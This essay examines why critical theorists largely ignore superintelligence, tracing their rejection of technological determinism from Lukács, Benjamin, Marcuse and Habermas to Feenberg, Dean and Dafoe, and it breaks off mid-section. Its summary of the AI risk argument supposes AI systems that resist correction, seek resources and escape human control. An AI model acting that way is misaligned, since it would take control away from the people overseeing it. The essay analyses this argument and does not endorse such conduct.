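# Why critical theory avoids superintelligence: its rejection of technological determinism and its distrust of futurology

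## What critical theory is, and what it leaves out about superintelligence

Critical theory is a tradition of social criticism that began between the two world wars among philosophers and social scientists at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, Germany. Critical theorists study a society to help its members free themselves from domination, and since the 1930s they have written a good deal about technology as a means of domination. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Some AI researchers argue that companies may build such a system and then lose control of it, perhaps killing everyone. Critical theorists have written very little about this possibility. When they do, they mostly discuss the people who fear it and how those people benefit from fearing it.

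### The Frankfurt School and its successors

*Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Robin Celikates and Jeffrey Flynn (2023), traces the programme to a lecture Max Horkheimer gave in 1931, when he became director of the Institute for Social Research, founded in 1923. Horkheimer wanted philosophers to work alongside economists, psychologists and students of culture. Karl Marx had expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism, but many German workers turned to fascism amid economic crisis and mass unemployment. Horkheimer and his colleagues wanted to understand why people accept, and even defend, arrangements that seem to go against their own interests. The Nazis soon closed the Institute, and its members, most of them Jewish, continued this work in exile. Horkheimer re-established the Institute at Columbia University in New York in 1934,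 and it returned to Frankfurt after the war.

The best-known members of this first generation, besides Horkheimer, were Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and Walter Benjamin. They never agreed about technology. Benjamin hoped in 1936 that photography and film would make culture more democratic, while Adorno thought they taught people to conform. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they first circulated in 1944, Horkheimer and Adorno argued that reason was supposed to free people from fear but had shrunk to instrumental reason, the calculation of means to given ends. They argued that this kind of reason then served to dominate people as well as nature. Marcuse extended the argument to the affluent United States in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964).

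Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the second generation, objected that critics who find domination in all reasoning leave themselves no basis for their own criticism. He looked for a standard in everyday speech, because people who argue in earnest already assume that the better argument should win. He thought markets and bureaucracies have a legitimate place but do harm when they take over parts of life that depend on people reaching an understanding. Axel Honneth, of the third generation, shifted attention from argument to recognition, the acknowledgement from others that a person needs to live a self-directed life. Nancy Fraser, of the same generation, criticised the school for ignoring the feminist movement and later brought capitalism back to the centre of its work.

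Celikates and Flynn also describe a broader sense of "critical theory" that includes feminist theory, critical race theory and postcolonial theory. Many present-day critics of AI fall under this broader sense. They study biased software, surveillance and the badly paid labour behind AI products, and ask who gains. A well-known example is the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. These critics vary widely in how much they owe to the Frankfurt School, so a finding about DAIR may not apply to scholars of Adorno.

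### Judging a society by its own claims

In a 1937 essay, Horkheimer contrasted critical theory with what he called traditional theory. A traditional social scientist takes the existing order as given and looks for regularities in it, much as a physicist would. Horkheimer accepted empirical research but objected that this scientist never asks what part the research plays in keeping the order going. A critical theorist asks this question and wants the answer to help people who are trying to change their situation.

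Critical theory's characteristic method is immanent critique. Immanent critics look for standards that a society's own practices imply, including some its members have never spelled out, and try to show that the same practices keep people from meeting them. Members can dismiss a standard of justice brought from outside as foreign, and a critic who cites only the rules they already acknowledge can accuse them of little more than hypocrisy. Honneth, for example, argues that people justify modern law, markets and families by the freedom these give to individuals, so anyone these institutions leave unfree can use that justification to criticize them. The method needs an existing practice to work on, so it can be applied to the companies trying to build superintelligence but not to a machine that nobody has built.

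Much of this criticism concerns ideology: beliefs that present a social arrangement as natural or necessary and so help preserve it. Following the philosophers Raymond Geuss and Rahel Jaeggi, Celikates and Flynn give ideological beliefs three features: they are false or distorted, they help stabilise relations of domination, and they grow out of those relations in ways the believers do not see. Suppose most people in a town think that anyone without a job is lazy. A critical theorist would call this belief ideology if jobs are in fact scarce, the belief keeps the unemployed from protesting, and the town's way of handing out jobs makes the belief look plausible. Unlike propaganda, ideology does not require anyone to lie.

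### The argument for AI risk

People use the terms in the superintelligence debate inconsistently. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but its exact definition is disputed. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, for instance, describes generally intelligent systems as ones that "match or surpass" human intelligence, which blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence. Definitions of superintelligence vary too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* requires only that an AI be generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, by any margin. Agentic AI means systems that pursue goals over many steps by taking actions with little human direction; companies already sell these. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

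Those who think that superintelligence poses such a risk argue in roughly four steps.

1. Capability: developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, including the work of designing better AI.
2. Goals: these systems pursue goals, because that makes them useful, and their makers have no reliable way to give them exactly the goals they intend.
3. Loss of control: a system with almost any goal will do better at it by staying switched on and gaining resources, so a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, and a capable enough one succeeds.
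4. Harm: people lose the power to decide their own future, or die, because the system acts against them or because it uses up what they need to live.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical review of recent warnings, credits the classic version of the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this version, an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence, which leads to lethal misalignment, a deadly mismatch between a system's goals and what people want. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in the 1960s as a runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a more able one. The explosion makes the argument more alarming because it leaves little time to react, but the later steps could still follow if ordinary research reached the same level of ability more slowly.

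The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has recently made this argument. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) calls MIRI the largest and most established organisation concerned with existential risk from AI. It quotes MIRI's staff, who write that "goal-oriented behavior is economically useful" and that the leading companies are trying to produce it. They say the harm might come directly or "as a side-effect of other operations". No step of the argument requires the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. The second step is largely a claim about business, that firms build agents because agents sell, so one would expect critical theorists to have views on it.

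### Silence, dismissal and redescription

The neglect of superintelligence is odd because the theme is so close to critical theory's own. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote in the 1940s that thought had turned into an automatic process, imitating the machine it had produced, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine". They called such thought reified. (Reification means treating a relation between people as if it were a thing with powers of its own; the Frankfurt School took the concept from a 1923 essay by Georg Lukács.) They were worried about what calculation does to human thinking, not about a machine that would outthink its makers, but a reader of that sentence would still expect their successors to have taken up superintelligence.

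Critical theorists and their allies respond to superintelligence with silence, dismissal or redescription, and an explanation of one response may not apply to the others. Silent writers never mention the subject. Those who dismiss it argue that it deserves little attention because the machines are impossible or far off, or because other problems are more urgent. Those who redescribe it may discuss it at length as a story, a faith or a bid for power, but they leave aside whether the machines could arrive and escape control. News about AI could overturn a dismissal, which depends on facts about machines and priorities, while a redescription can be correct whatever the machines turn out to do.

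The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on critical theory mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial intelligence, although Celikates and Flynn published it in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Its survey of present crises has headings for economic, ecological and political crises. The Berlin Journal of Critical Theory opened 2026 with five articles, on public space, Adorno's analysis of an agitator's radio addresses, feminism, contemplation and the Freudian uncanny. None of the eight articles in the journal's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025) has AI in its title. Fabian Freyenhagen, the guest editor, writes in his introduction that the present is taking on ever more catastrophic forms, but he does not mention AI. Editors of other journals in the field also devoted recent issues to other subjects, as in New German Critique's *German Memory Politics at a Crossroads*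 (2026), Critical Times' *Climate Crisis Politics* (2026) and Thesis Eleven's *The Philippine Condition* (2026).

All this is weak evidence. An article's title is a poor guide to its contents. Guest editors choose a theme, and a special section on the Philippines would probably leave out superintelligence whatever its editor thought of it. Two issues are a small part of a journal now in its tenth volume, and the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory published another special issue in July 2026. There is also no comparison group, and many philosophy journals with no link to Frankfurt might look the same over a few issues. Counting how often "superintelligence" and "climate" appear in the full texts of this and other journals would give much stronger evidence.

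The encyclopedia entry is somewhat better evidence, since Celikates and Flynn set out to survey a whole tradition. But they also record how late the Frankfurt School came to gender, race, colonialism and ecology, so lateness may be all there is to see here. (Gerard Delanty and Neal Harris argue that contemporary critical theorists have neglected technology in general.)

Critical theory is not completely silent on superintelligence. *L'Intelligence Artificielle, c'est la Guerre* (2026) applies Benjamin to AI. Benjamin thought that capitalism generates more technical power than the private economy can absorb, and that war gives the surplus an outlet. The essay treats this as a worrying prediction about where AI may lead. *Whose Survival?* (Højme, 2019) draws on Judith Butler's Adorno Prize lecture to criticise transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Højme argues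 that transhumanists make universal claims about things like "Earth-originating intelligent life" and lose sight of actual lives.

Some critics are blunter than others in dismissing superintelligence. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, responding to an open letter on AI with more than 27,000 signatures, asks whether a machine takeover isn't simply more exciting than long struggles over reproductive rights, housing or a living wage. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) are more careful in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object that superintelligence and AGI receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. Their argument is about priorities and leaves open whether the four steps are sound.

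Several works redescribe AI, or fears about it, in other terms. e-flux's *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* treats the fear that supercomputers will awaken as a case of people seeing minds where there are none, usually as "a substitute for confronting more fundamental political issues". Ali (2024), in *Ai and/as racialised political theology*, reads AI through political theology, with help from critical race theory and decolonial thought. Other works examine the effects of talk about superintelligence. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Bareis and Ackerl treat catastrophic AI as a narrative that already shapes policy decisions and makes them hard to reverse. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes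 the field's bold predictions to vague basic concepts, the worldviews of those involved and opportunism, which comes close to calling the forecasts ideology.

Historical Materialism's *I Am Afraid of AI* expresses fear of AI, which it expects to be "a key tool" in killing and injuring people. It locates the danger in how people will use the tool, so it leaves out the third step of the risk argument, in which the machine itself escapes control.

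A search for texts about superintelligence finds only writers who discuss it, so these examples show that dismissal and redescription occur, but not how common they are. Few of these writers belong to the Frankfurt School tradition itself. In this small sample, silence seems more typical of the academic heirs of Adorno and Habermas, while dismissal and redescription seem more typical of the wider group of AI critics.

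### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev make the comparison more systematically. They study what the scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls sociotechnical imaginaries, which are visions of a desirable future that a group shares and expects science and technology to bring about. They chose one text for each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) for those who warn of existential risk; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen for the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible; and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critical AI scholars. They asked the same questions about each text on four dimensions.

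| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction or disempowerment, unless governments halt or strictly regulate AI | Growth and abundance through ever more technology | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival; all of humanity loses if a superintelligence has the wrong goals | Markets, ambition and merit; builders drive progress and regulators obstruct it | Solidarity, shared authorship and a redistribution of resources |
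| Role of science and technology | Can do great good, but becomes uncontrollable once AI does the research | The source of material and moral progress | Always political, and answerable to community needs |
| Determinism or agency | Near-certain catastrophe without a global "off switch" | Prosperity, provided nobody obstructs the market | Deeper inequality, unless communities organise against it |

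Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding, which concerns the last row, is that all three texts are deterministic. They include DAIR's, whose writers reject determinism about technology but, on this reading, replace it with determinism about society. This stretches the word, because each camp makes a conditional forecast and favours a single remedy. MIRI's staff, for example, call for an off switch because they think governments could still choose one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the critical scholars inconsistently, saying that they regard governance as futile and, in the next sentence, that they favour regulation and have influenced the European Union's AI Act.

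The DAIR column matters most for the question of neglect. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that DAIR neither fears AI as an existential threat nor celebrates it as an engine of growth, and regards both attitudes as distractions from real risks. That would be dismissal rather than neglect. But DAIR's text is the oldest of the three, so it cannot be a reply to the other two. It also sets out how to conduct research, down to paying participants for their time, so it is an unlikely place to find a considered view of superintelligence. A single text per camp is limited evidence, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot.

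They themselves prefer what they call pragmatic governance, in which regulators learn from harms they can observe and treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test. They raise the objection that nobody can observe some catastrophes until it is too late. They answer that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island while also modelling disasters that had not happened. But they grant that people who lose control of a powerful AI might get no second chance, and they leave open whether the nuclear analogy holds. That is a large concession, since the third step of the risk argument is frightening largely because there might be no second chance.

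Three commitments might explain why so few critical theorists reach that step. Critical theorists hold that technology does not follow a fixed path of its own. They also hold that interests, institutions and conflicts determine which technologies people build, what form these take and what effects they have. And they suspect that pictures of the future tend to serve those who hold power now.

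## The case against technological determinism

Technological determinism can mean either of two claims, which Andrew Feenberg, an American philosopher who studied with Marcuse, distinguishes in *Democratic Rationalization*. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, through a single series of necessary stages. The second is that social institutions have to adapt to whatever the technology requires, so that its social effects follow from the technology alone. A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might think that any industrial society would eventually have discovered nuclear fission, but that politics decided whether it led to bombs or power stations. Someone else might think that engineers could easily have settled on an alternative to the petrol car, but that once they had chosen it, suburbs and motorways were bound to follow.

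Critical theorists reject both claims. Feenberg's best example against forced adaptation is the English debate over the Factory Bill of 1844. Lord Ashley wanted the law to protect women and children in the factories. Sir J. Graham, speaking for the owners, replied that shorter hours would conflict with the depreciation cycle of the machinery, reduce wages and prove "fatal" in competition with foreign manufacturers. The reformers eventually won, and the predicted disaster did not happen. Factory work became more intense, and children went to school instead of work. They later started work with more skill and discipline, which engineers then took for granted when designing machines. The case shows that an alleged technical necessity can be false, but not that all of them are, so it doesn't establish Feenberg's much broader conclusion that technology is "just another dependent social variable."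 Feenberg relies on studies of design choices, such as the early rivalry between two kinds of bicycle, to argue against the claim that technology develops along a fixed track.

### A quarrel among Marxists

The forerunners of critical theory first opposed determinism among their fellow Marxists. Marx had argued that history moves through a contradiction between the forces of production and the relations of production, or roughly, between what a society can make and who owns and controls production. Ben Brewster, in *Lukács on Bukharin's "Theory of Historical Materialism"* (reposted 2012), explains that this theory becomes determinist if only the relations count as social, because the forces must then be pure technology, and technology decides the structure of every society. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, came close to this reading in a popular textbook of 1921.

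In *Technology and Social Relations*, his 1925 review of Bukharin's textbook, Lukács objected that technology is only one part of the forces of production and that its own development needs explaining. He argued that treating technology as the self-sufficient basis of history explains society by a force outside it, much as earlier writers had done with climate. His main example was ancient slavery. Bukharin had written that new techniques made slave labour impossible, because slaves ruin complex machinery. Lukács thought this had the causation backwards. Slavery was a wasteful way of controlling labour, and while it lasted nobody could organise work rationally, so no rational technique could develop. Medieval Europe's shortage of labour set a new course for technical development. Lukács made a similar point about the first capitalist workshops, which, as Marx had noted, used much the same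 methods as the guild craftsmen and differed mainly in how many people worked for one employer. Machines came later, after a social revolution had created a mass market for their products.

Lukács rejected technological determinism, though he did not deny that technology affects society in turn. He also held that the economy is always the first cause of historical change. His examples support this claim less well than they support his claim that technology is not always the first cause.

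Bukharin also thought that social scientists could predict as natural scientists do, and that they could not yet predict when events would happen only because they knew too little. Lukács replied that society has tendencies, and that no increase in knowledge would let anyone predict exactly when they would play out. He quoted Lenin's remark that no situation is absolutely hopeless and that only practice can prove otherwise. Brewster adds that prediction draws attention away from what revolutionaries could do and towards whether the fall of capitalism is inevitable. Lukács still allowed critics to describe where a society is heading, provided they remember that people can change it.

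Walter Benjamin thought that German workers had suffered badly for forgetting this. In the eleventh thesis of *On the Concept of History*, written in the first half of 1940, he claimed that nothing had corrupted them so much as the notion that they were "moving with the current". Their party, the Social Democrats, believed that technical development drove the current. It was then a short step to believing that factory work was already a political achievement because it furthered technical progress. They saw people's growing mastery of nature but missed what Benjamin called "the retrogression of society". In a related note, he compared their idea of time to an anteroom in which one could wait calmly for the revolution.

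Benjamin's argument is about how believing in determinism affects people. Unlike Lukács's examples, it gives no reason to think determinism is false, since a belief can be disabling and still be true. But it does explain why critical theorists have treated determinism as a political danger as well as a mistake about history.

### Marcuse on technological rationality

In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) described technology as a social process in which machinery is only one factor. He wrote that machinery by itself can promote liberty or authoritarian rule, abundance or scarcity. His evidence was Nazi Germany, whose rulers ran a highly mechanised and efficient economy in the interest of oppression and continued scarcity.

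Marcuse worried about a way of thinking he called technological rationality, in which people look for the most efficient means to goals they did not set. He gave the example of a man on a long car journey who picks his route from a highway map. Signs tell him where to stop, and there is even a parking space where the view is best. Everything is arranged for his benefit, and he does best by following directions. Marcuse thought that modern work and politics were coming to resemble this journey. Each instruction is so sensible that anyone who insists on choosing for himself looks like a crank. People who obey a large firm believe they are obeying reason, when they are also obeying whoever runs the firm. He argued that even the gap between experts and everyone else owed more to how society divides power than to how it divides work.

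By *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), Marcuse had given up the idea that machinery is neutral. He now held that a society makes "an initial choice between historical alternatives" and that its dominant interests settle the choice. Once the choice has shaped the basic institutions, it tends to shut out other options and determine how the whole society develops. Choosing again may then be very hard, but Marcuse thought the trend could be reversed because the power of the machine is only "the stored-up and projected power of man".

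Scholars disagree about how far this departs from determinism. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds a second strand in Marcuse's thought, in which technical reason inherently serves domination, not only under capitalism. Abromeit reads Marcuse as a Marxist for whom social and historical factors ultimately determine technology. On either reading, Marcuse thought a society could lock itself into a technology. Anyone who accepts this should be able to imagine people building something they cannot undo.

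### The technocracy debate

In West Germany, some of the best-known defenders of technical necessity were conservatives. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, cites the historian Dirk van Laak, who distinguishes two currents of postwar conservatism. The one that prevailed embraced modern technology and central planning, while the other set eternal Christian values against modernity.

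In the early 1960s, the sociologist Helmut Schelsky gave this second current its boldest thesis, which Greven (1987) quotes at length in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*. Schelsky argued that in a scientific and technical civilisation, the power of persons over persons gives way to *Sachgesetzlichkeit*, a necessity inherent in the matter itself. If there is one best way to run a railway, for example, citizens have no choice to vote on. He concluded that democracy was losing its classical substance. Critics called this outlook technocracy, meaning rule by people who present political choices as technical necessities for experts to settle.

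Young left-wing social scientists, including Claus Offe and Dieter Senghaas, attacked the thesis. Looking back on the debate, Greven thought Schelsky was wrong about both engineering and politics. Engineers usually have several workable solutions to a problem, and what they call the one best way is often the most profitable way under existing conditions. They can at least compare two machines by their efficiency, but citizens who disagree about values have no such common measure. Taking weapons and the private car as examples, Greven thought nobody who asked who gained from them could believe that technical necessity alone had produced West Germany's arsenals or its roads.

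In *Technology and Science as 'Ideology'* (1968), Habermas argued that the apparent independence of technical progress had itself become an ideology. When people believe that progress dictates policy, they stop discussing practical questions, by which he meant questions about ethics, politics and how to live. But he followed Marcuse only partway and, as the Los Angeles Review of Books notes, moved away from the hope for a new and gentler technology that would end the domination of nature. He distinguished two kinds of rationalisation and accepted that technical progress had already forced institutions to reorganise. He wanted to limit technical thinking, markets and bureaucracies to their proper roles, and had less to say about changing the machines.

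In the 1960s, a critical theorist could evidently oppose technological determinism and still take a warning of catastrophe seriously, which makes the later neglect of superintelligence harder to explain. Voskuhl reports the historian Matthew Specter's view that Habermas found his model for challenging technocracy in the atomic scientists who campaigned in public to warn about a technology that might destroy humanity. The same danger led to the founding of the Max Planck Institute that Habermas later helped to direct.

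Greven was more suspicious of such warnings. He complained that radical critics of technology in the 1980s had copied Schelsky's mistake in reverse. They claimed that some risks were so incalculable, or some harms so irreversible, that ordinary politics had no right to decide about them. Greven did not deny the dangers, but he argued that somebody still has to decide, and that no fact about a technology can replace that decision.

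### Feenberg's alternative, and a word of reproach

In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), Feenberg turned these objections into a general position and set it against two rival theories. Instrumental theorists regard technologies as neutral tools that serve their users' purposes. Substantive theorists, such as Jacques Ellul and Martin Heidegger, think technology is a culture of its own that overruns every tradition, whatever people intend. Feenberg illustrates the difference with fast food. An instrumentalist sees a nourishing meal without needless social complications, while a substantive theorist sees that families have lost the ritual of eating together, although nobody decided to give it up.

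Feenberg thinks that people who see technology as a neutral tool and people who see it as a culture of domination share a "take it or leave it" attitude. The first group can argue only about how widely to use technology, and the second can only submit to it or retreat to a simpler life. Neither expects anyone to change the technology itself. Feenberg argues that designers build the values of ruling groups into machines and procedures before anyone uses them, so different people could build in different values. Computer designers, for example, can set out to tighten control over workers or to help people communicate. He therefore calls technology "a scene of struggle". Feenberg admits that industrial societies have so far grown more alike, and that the Frankfurt School never gave a concrete account of the new technology it called for. His case for alternatives therefore rests more on particular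 designs than on any society that has taken another path.

By the time Feenberg was writing, "determinist" was already an insult. In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviewed the 20 references that Google Scholar ranked highest for "technological determinism" in each of three leading journals on technology and society. He concluded that scholars predominantly use the term to dismiss other people's claims. His sample comes from historians and sociologists of technology, so it offers little direct evidence about readers of Adorno. But critical theorists do share the political objection to determinism, since, as Dotson (2015) remarks, scholars widely recognise that it has an antidemocratic slant.

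Dafoe thinks technological determinism deserves more respect, because military and economic competition can push societies down a narrow path. He also finds that the term is used mainly to dismiss other people's views, so critics in the AI debate may apply it to people who never claimed that any outcome was fixed.

### From inevitability to superintelligence

Critics rarely spell out how they get from rejecting determinism to leaving superintelligence alone. The argument seems to run roughly like this:

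1. People who forecast superintelligence believe that it is coming whatever anyone decides.
2. No technology comes whatever anyone decides, because people with money and power choose what to build.
3. So the forecast is mistaken.
4. A mistaken belief that spreads widely probably serves somebody, and this one brings AI companies investment and discourages resistance.
5. So critics should study who spreads the belief and what they gain, and can leave aside whether such a machine would escape human control.

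In *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, a 2023 essay for the magazine spiked, Lewis comes close to the opening premise when he accuses those who expect AI to develop agency of "an extreme form of technological determinism". He quotes Marx in support, but he is not a critical theorist. His accusation is odd as it stands, since someone can believe that a machine might act on its own and still believe that society has a say in whether to build it.

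In *The inevitability fetish* (2026), the political theorist Jodi Dean asks why anyone would think a particular technology inevitable. Nobody had to turn graphics cards for video games into the basis of modern AI, and nobody then had to scale it up as fast as possible. She calls inevitability a fetish because the people who assert it need others to believe it. If AI were certain to arrive, its builders would not have to keep saying so. Investors put in billions because AI is supposedly inevitable, and the money pays for the data, computers and energy that would make it so.

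Dean distinguishes three claims about AI's inevitability that people tend to merge: we cannot stop it, we should not stop it, and we should make and spread it as fast as we can. She compares AI to death. Nobody can stop death, but few conclude that we should not try to postpone it, and only a monster concludes that we should hasten it. The comparison works well because the first claim is a prediction, and the advice in the other two does not follow from it. Someone who believed that superintelligence was certain could still want to delay it for as long as possible.

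Towards the end, Dean wonders whether determinism is the real belief. She finds beneath it a belief about human nature, that the strong will always pursue more strength. On this reading, technology billionaires who call AI inevitable mean that "we can do this and will do this". Dean writes about AI in general and does not discuss superintelligence, so the final step of the numbered argument goes beyond hers, and she may not accept it.

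### Four claims about superintelligence

Whether the argument works depends on what people who talk about superintelligence actually believe. Four claims are easy to confuse:

- Companies or governments will build it whatever anyone does.
- They will build it unless someone stops them.
- If they build it by present methods, it will probably escape control.
- The technology alone fixes what it does to society.

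If anti-determinism is sound, it refutes the claim that someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does. Some people do believe this claim. *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025), a Guardian column by Garrison Lovely, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". It also quotes the manifesto of the effective accelerationists, who compare progress to an engine and declare that it "cannot be stopped". Dean's criticism fits them well, but the opening premise is false of the people who warn most loudly. Lovely fears that AGI could wipe out humanity and also insists that no technology is inevitable, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

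(A reader of Dean's essay objected that AI really is unstoppable, since people already share models for free and one person built a popular AI agent in early 2026. This is a fair point about recalling software that is already in circulation. It is a weaker point about future systems, if building them takes the billions that Dean describes.)

The claim that companies will build superintelligence unless someone stops them is a forecast about people, based on who has the money, what they want and how little stands in their way. It describes a tendency in Lukács's sense. Dean's own view of the strong supports it, because if they take whatever power they can reach, they will build superintelligence unless someone prevents it. Competition adds further pressure. In 1941 Marcuse quoted the economist Thorstein Veblen's remark that one competitor's technical advantage becomes a necessity to all the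 others. A critic can still dispute the forecast, for instance by arguing that the money will run out or that the methods will fail, but the argument that technology has no logic of its own does not count against it.

*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) is an example of how easily the two forecasts are confused. It calls all of the many warnings about technology since 1945 deterministic, on the grounds that "only forceful interventions, adaptations and management can limit or neuter the peril". Like Oldenburg and Papyshev, it applies the word "deterministic" to conditional forecasts.

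Whether superintelligence would escape control if companies built it by present methods is a question about how a kind of machine behaves. An engineer who says that a boiler without a safety valve will probably burst is not a determinist, even if capitalism explains why the factory has a boiler and why the owner saved money on the valve. The phrase "by present methods" also leaves room for other designs, which Feenberg would want critics to examine. Lewis would answer that technologies have flourished only because people adopted them and adapted them to their needs. But the technologies he has in mind could not plan to resist being adapted. The dispute is about whether a highly capable AI agent could, and the history of looms and bicycles does not settle it.

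Anti-determinists also have a strong case when someone treats the social effects of AI as fixed. Technology and Society gives the example of the US senator Bernie Sanders, who said in an October 2025 video that everybody agrees AI will have a transformative impact, as if it were a force from outside society. But he then proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the rich, so he too thinks that politics can alter the effects. Politics does seem able to alter the effects on jobs and wages, and the Factory Bill is a good precedent. The argument for existential risk needs the narrower claim that people's choices would count for little after they had lost control of AI. That would follow from the loss of control itself, and a critic cannot refute it with cases like that of 1844, in which people were in control throughout.

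Anti-determinism therefore counts against much of what AI companies say about their product, but it hardly weakens the case for banning it, because that case rests on what companies will do if left alone and how the resulting machine would behave.

### Whether warnings narrow people's choices

The critic's best reply is to grant all this and object that even a conditional warning affects which options people notice. This objection does not depend on calling anyone a determinist. If the public debate is about whether to build superintelligence or ban it, people return to the "take it or leave it" attitude that Feenberg criticised. They may never ask who should own AI, what they want it for, or whether quite different systems would serve them better.

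Warnings can also help bring about what they warn of. Technology and Society recalls the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard had mostly written. It warned President Roosevelt that nuclear chain reactions might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt's government eventually set up the Manhattan Project to build the bomb first. Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one, but the United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities. Einstein deeply regretted having signed the letter.

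The parallel with AI is imperfect, because Einstein's letter urged the government to speed up nuclear research, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI research. Still, people can believe a warning and ignore the advice that comes with it. Lovely reports that people in AI companies do this, reasoning that if they do not build AGI, someone less responsible will.

Other warnings have given people more options. Lovely points to the biologists of the 1970s who feared the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms. They first banned such experiments and later allowed them under regulation. The atomic scientists whom Habermas admired started a public debate about a matter that governments would have preferred to settle in private. Neither Dean nor Technology and Society tries to measure whether warnings about superintelligence have so far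 widened or narrowed the debate.

The reply also addresses only how the warnings affect people who hear them, and the warnings could be harmful but still correct. A critic who dislikes the choice between building superintelligence and banning it would presumably want to find a kind of AI that people could live with. Knowing whether present methods produce machines that escape control, and why, would help with that.

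## How competition can make a technology hard to refuse

A technological determinist can accept that people make every decision about technology. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended such a version of determinism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. On this view, groups that turn down a useful technology tend to lose wealth or independence to groups that adopt it, which leaves few paths open over a long enough period.

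Dafoe restated the theory in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. By then he worked on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, one of the companies competing to build AGI. Opponents of determinism often say that a technology merely opens a door. Dafoe agreed and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

### Competition as selection

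The theory resembles natural selection. Without anyone directing it, competition selects among what Dafoe calls ways of living, which are whole combinations of technology and social organisation, up to the size of a civilisation. In the short run a group can build more or less what it likes. Eventually it needs resources, and its rivals may have more of them. Over a longer period it may face a war. Dafoe's doctoral thesis put the natural environment above both competition for resources and war, since a society that beats its rivals can still ruin the land it lives on.

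Groups can feel competitive pressure without losing a war, because they can foresee what would happen if they fought one. Dafoe compares this to aircraft design, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard designs that would fail, rather than building planes and watching them crash.

His main case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. The sea made Japan hard to invade, so the choice held for about two centuries. In 1853 the American Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn every industrial art the West had. Japan's choice about firearms was real, but it lasted only as long as stronger powers left the country alone. Milner and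 Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues similarly that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion.

Dafoe thinks sociologists of technology missed this mechanism because they study small groups over short periods. A researcher who follows engineers through their meetings sees competing ideas and many dead ends, but will rarely see a war, though wars are common over centuries. Dafoe imagines a science of waves in which some researchers study wind and others study thrown rocks. Somebody then notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The wind and rock researchers would be wrong to dismiss this because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water. Both kinds of finding can be true, since engineers might decide the shape of the bicycle in meetings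 even if competition determines whether a country has railways.

The theory is harder to test than the Japanese case suggests. When people adopt a technology for fear of falling behind, an observer can attribute the choice to competition or to their belief in competition. Dafoe admits that one could equally say an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives them, as many critical theorists would. The difference matters because people can give up a mistaken belief about their rivals, but a real threat remains whatever they believe. Perry's ships posed a real threat to Japan, but Dafoe concedes that few cases are as clear and that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

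Dafoe also replies to critics who say that describing AGI as on its way deprives citizens of the agency to imagine AI differently. He answers that people who want to change history need an accurate model of what resists them, or they will push where the system pushes back just as hard. This is a fair reply, but it assumes that he has located the resistance correctly, and his employer would benefit if the public thought the race was unstoppable. Dafoe himself does not claim that it is. In the same interview, he says that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only as far as was safe, even if nobody had fully solved the problem of making AI do what people intend.

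### Marx's capitalist

Critical theorists should find much of this familiar. Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, sets out three propositions that seem to contradict one another:

- Non-determinism: technology has no imperatives that prevail everywhere, because its development depends on society.
- System convergence: under capitalism and Soviet communism alike, technology developed in ways that reproduced the power of the people in charge.
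- Rationality: people generally make technical choices on rational grounds, such as efficiency and expert knowledge.

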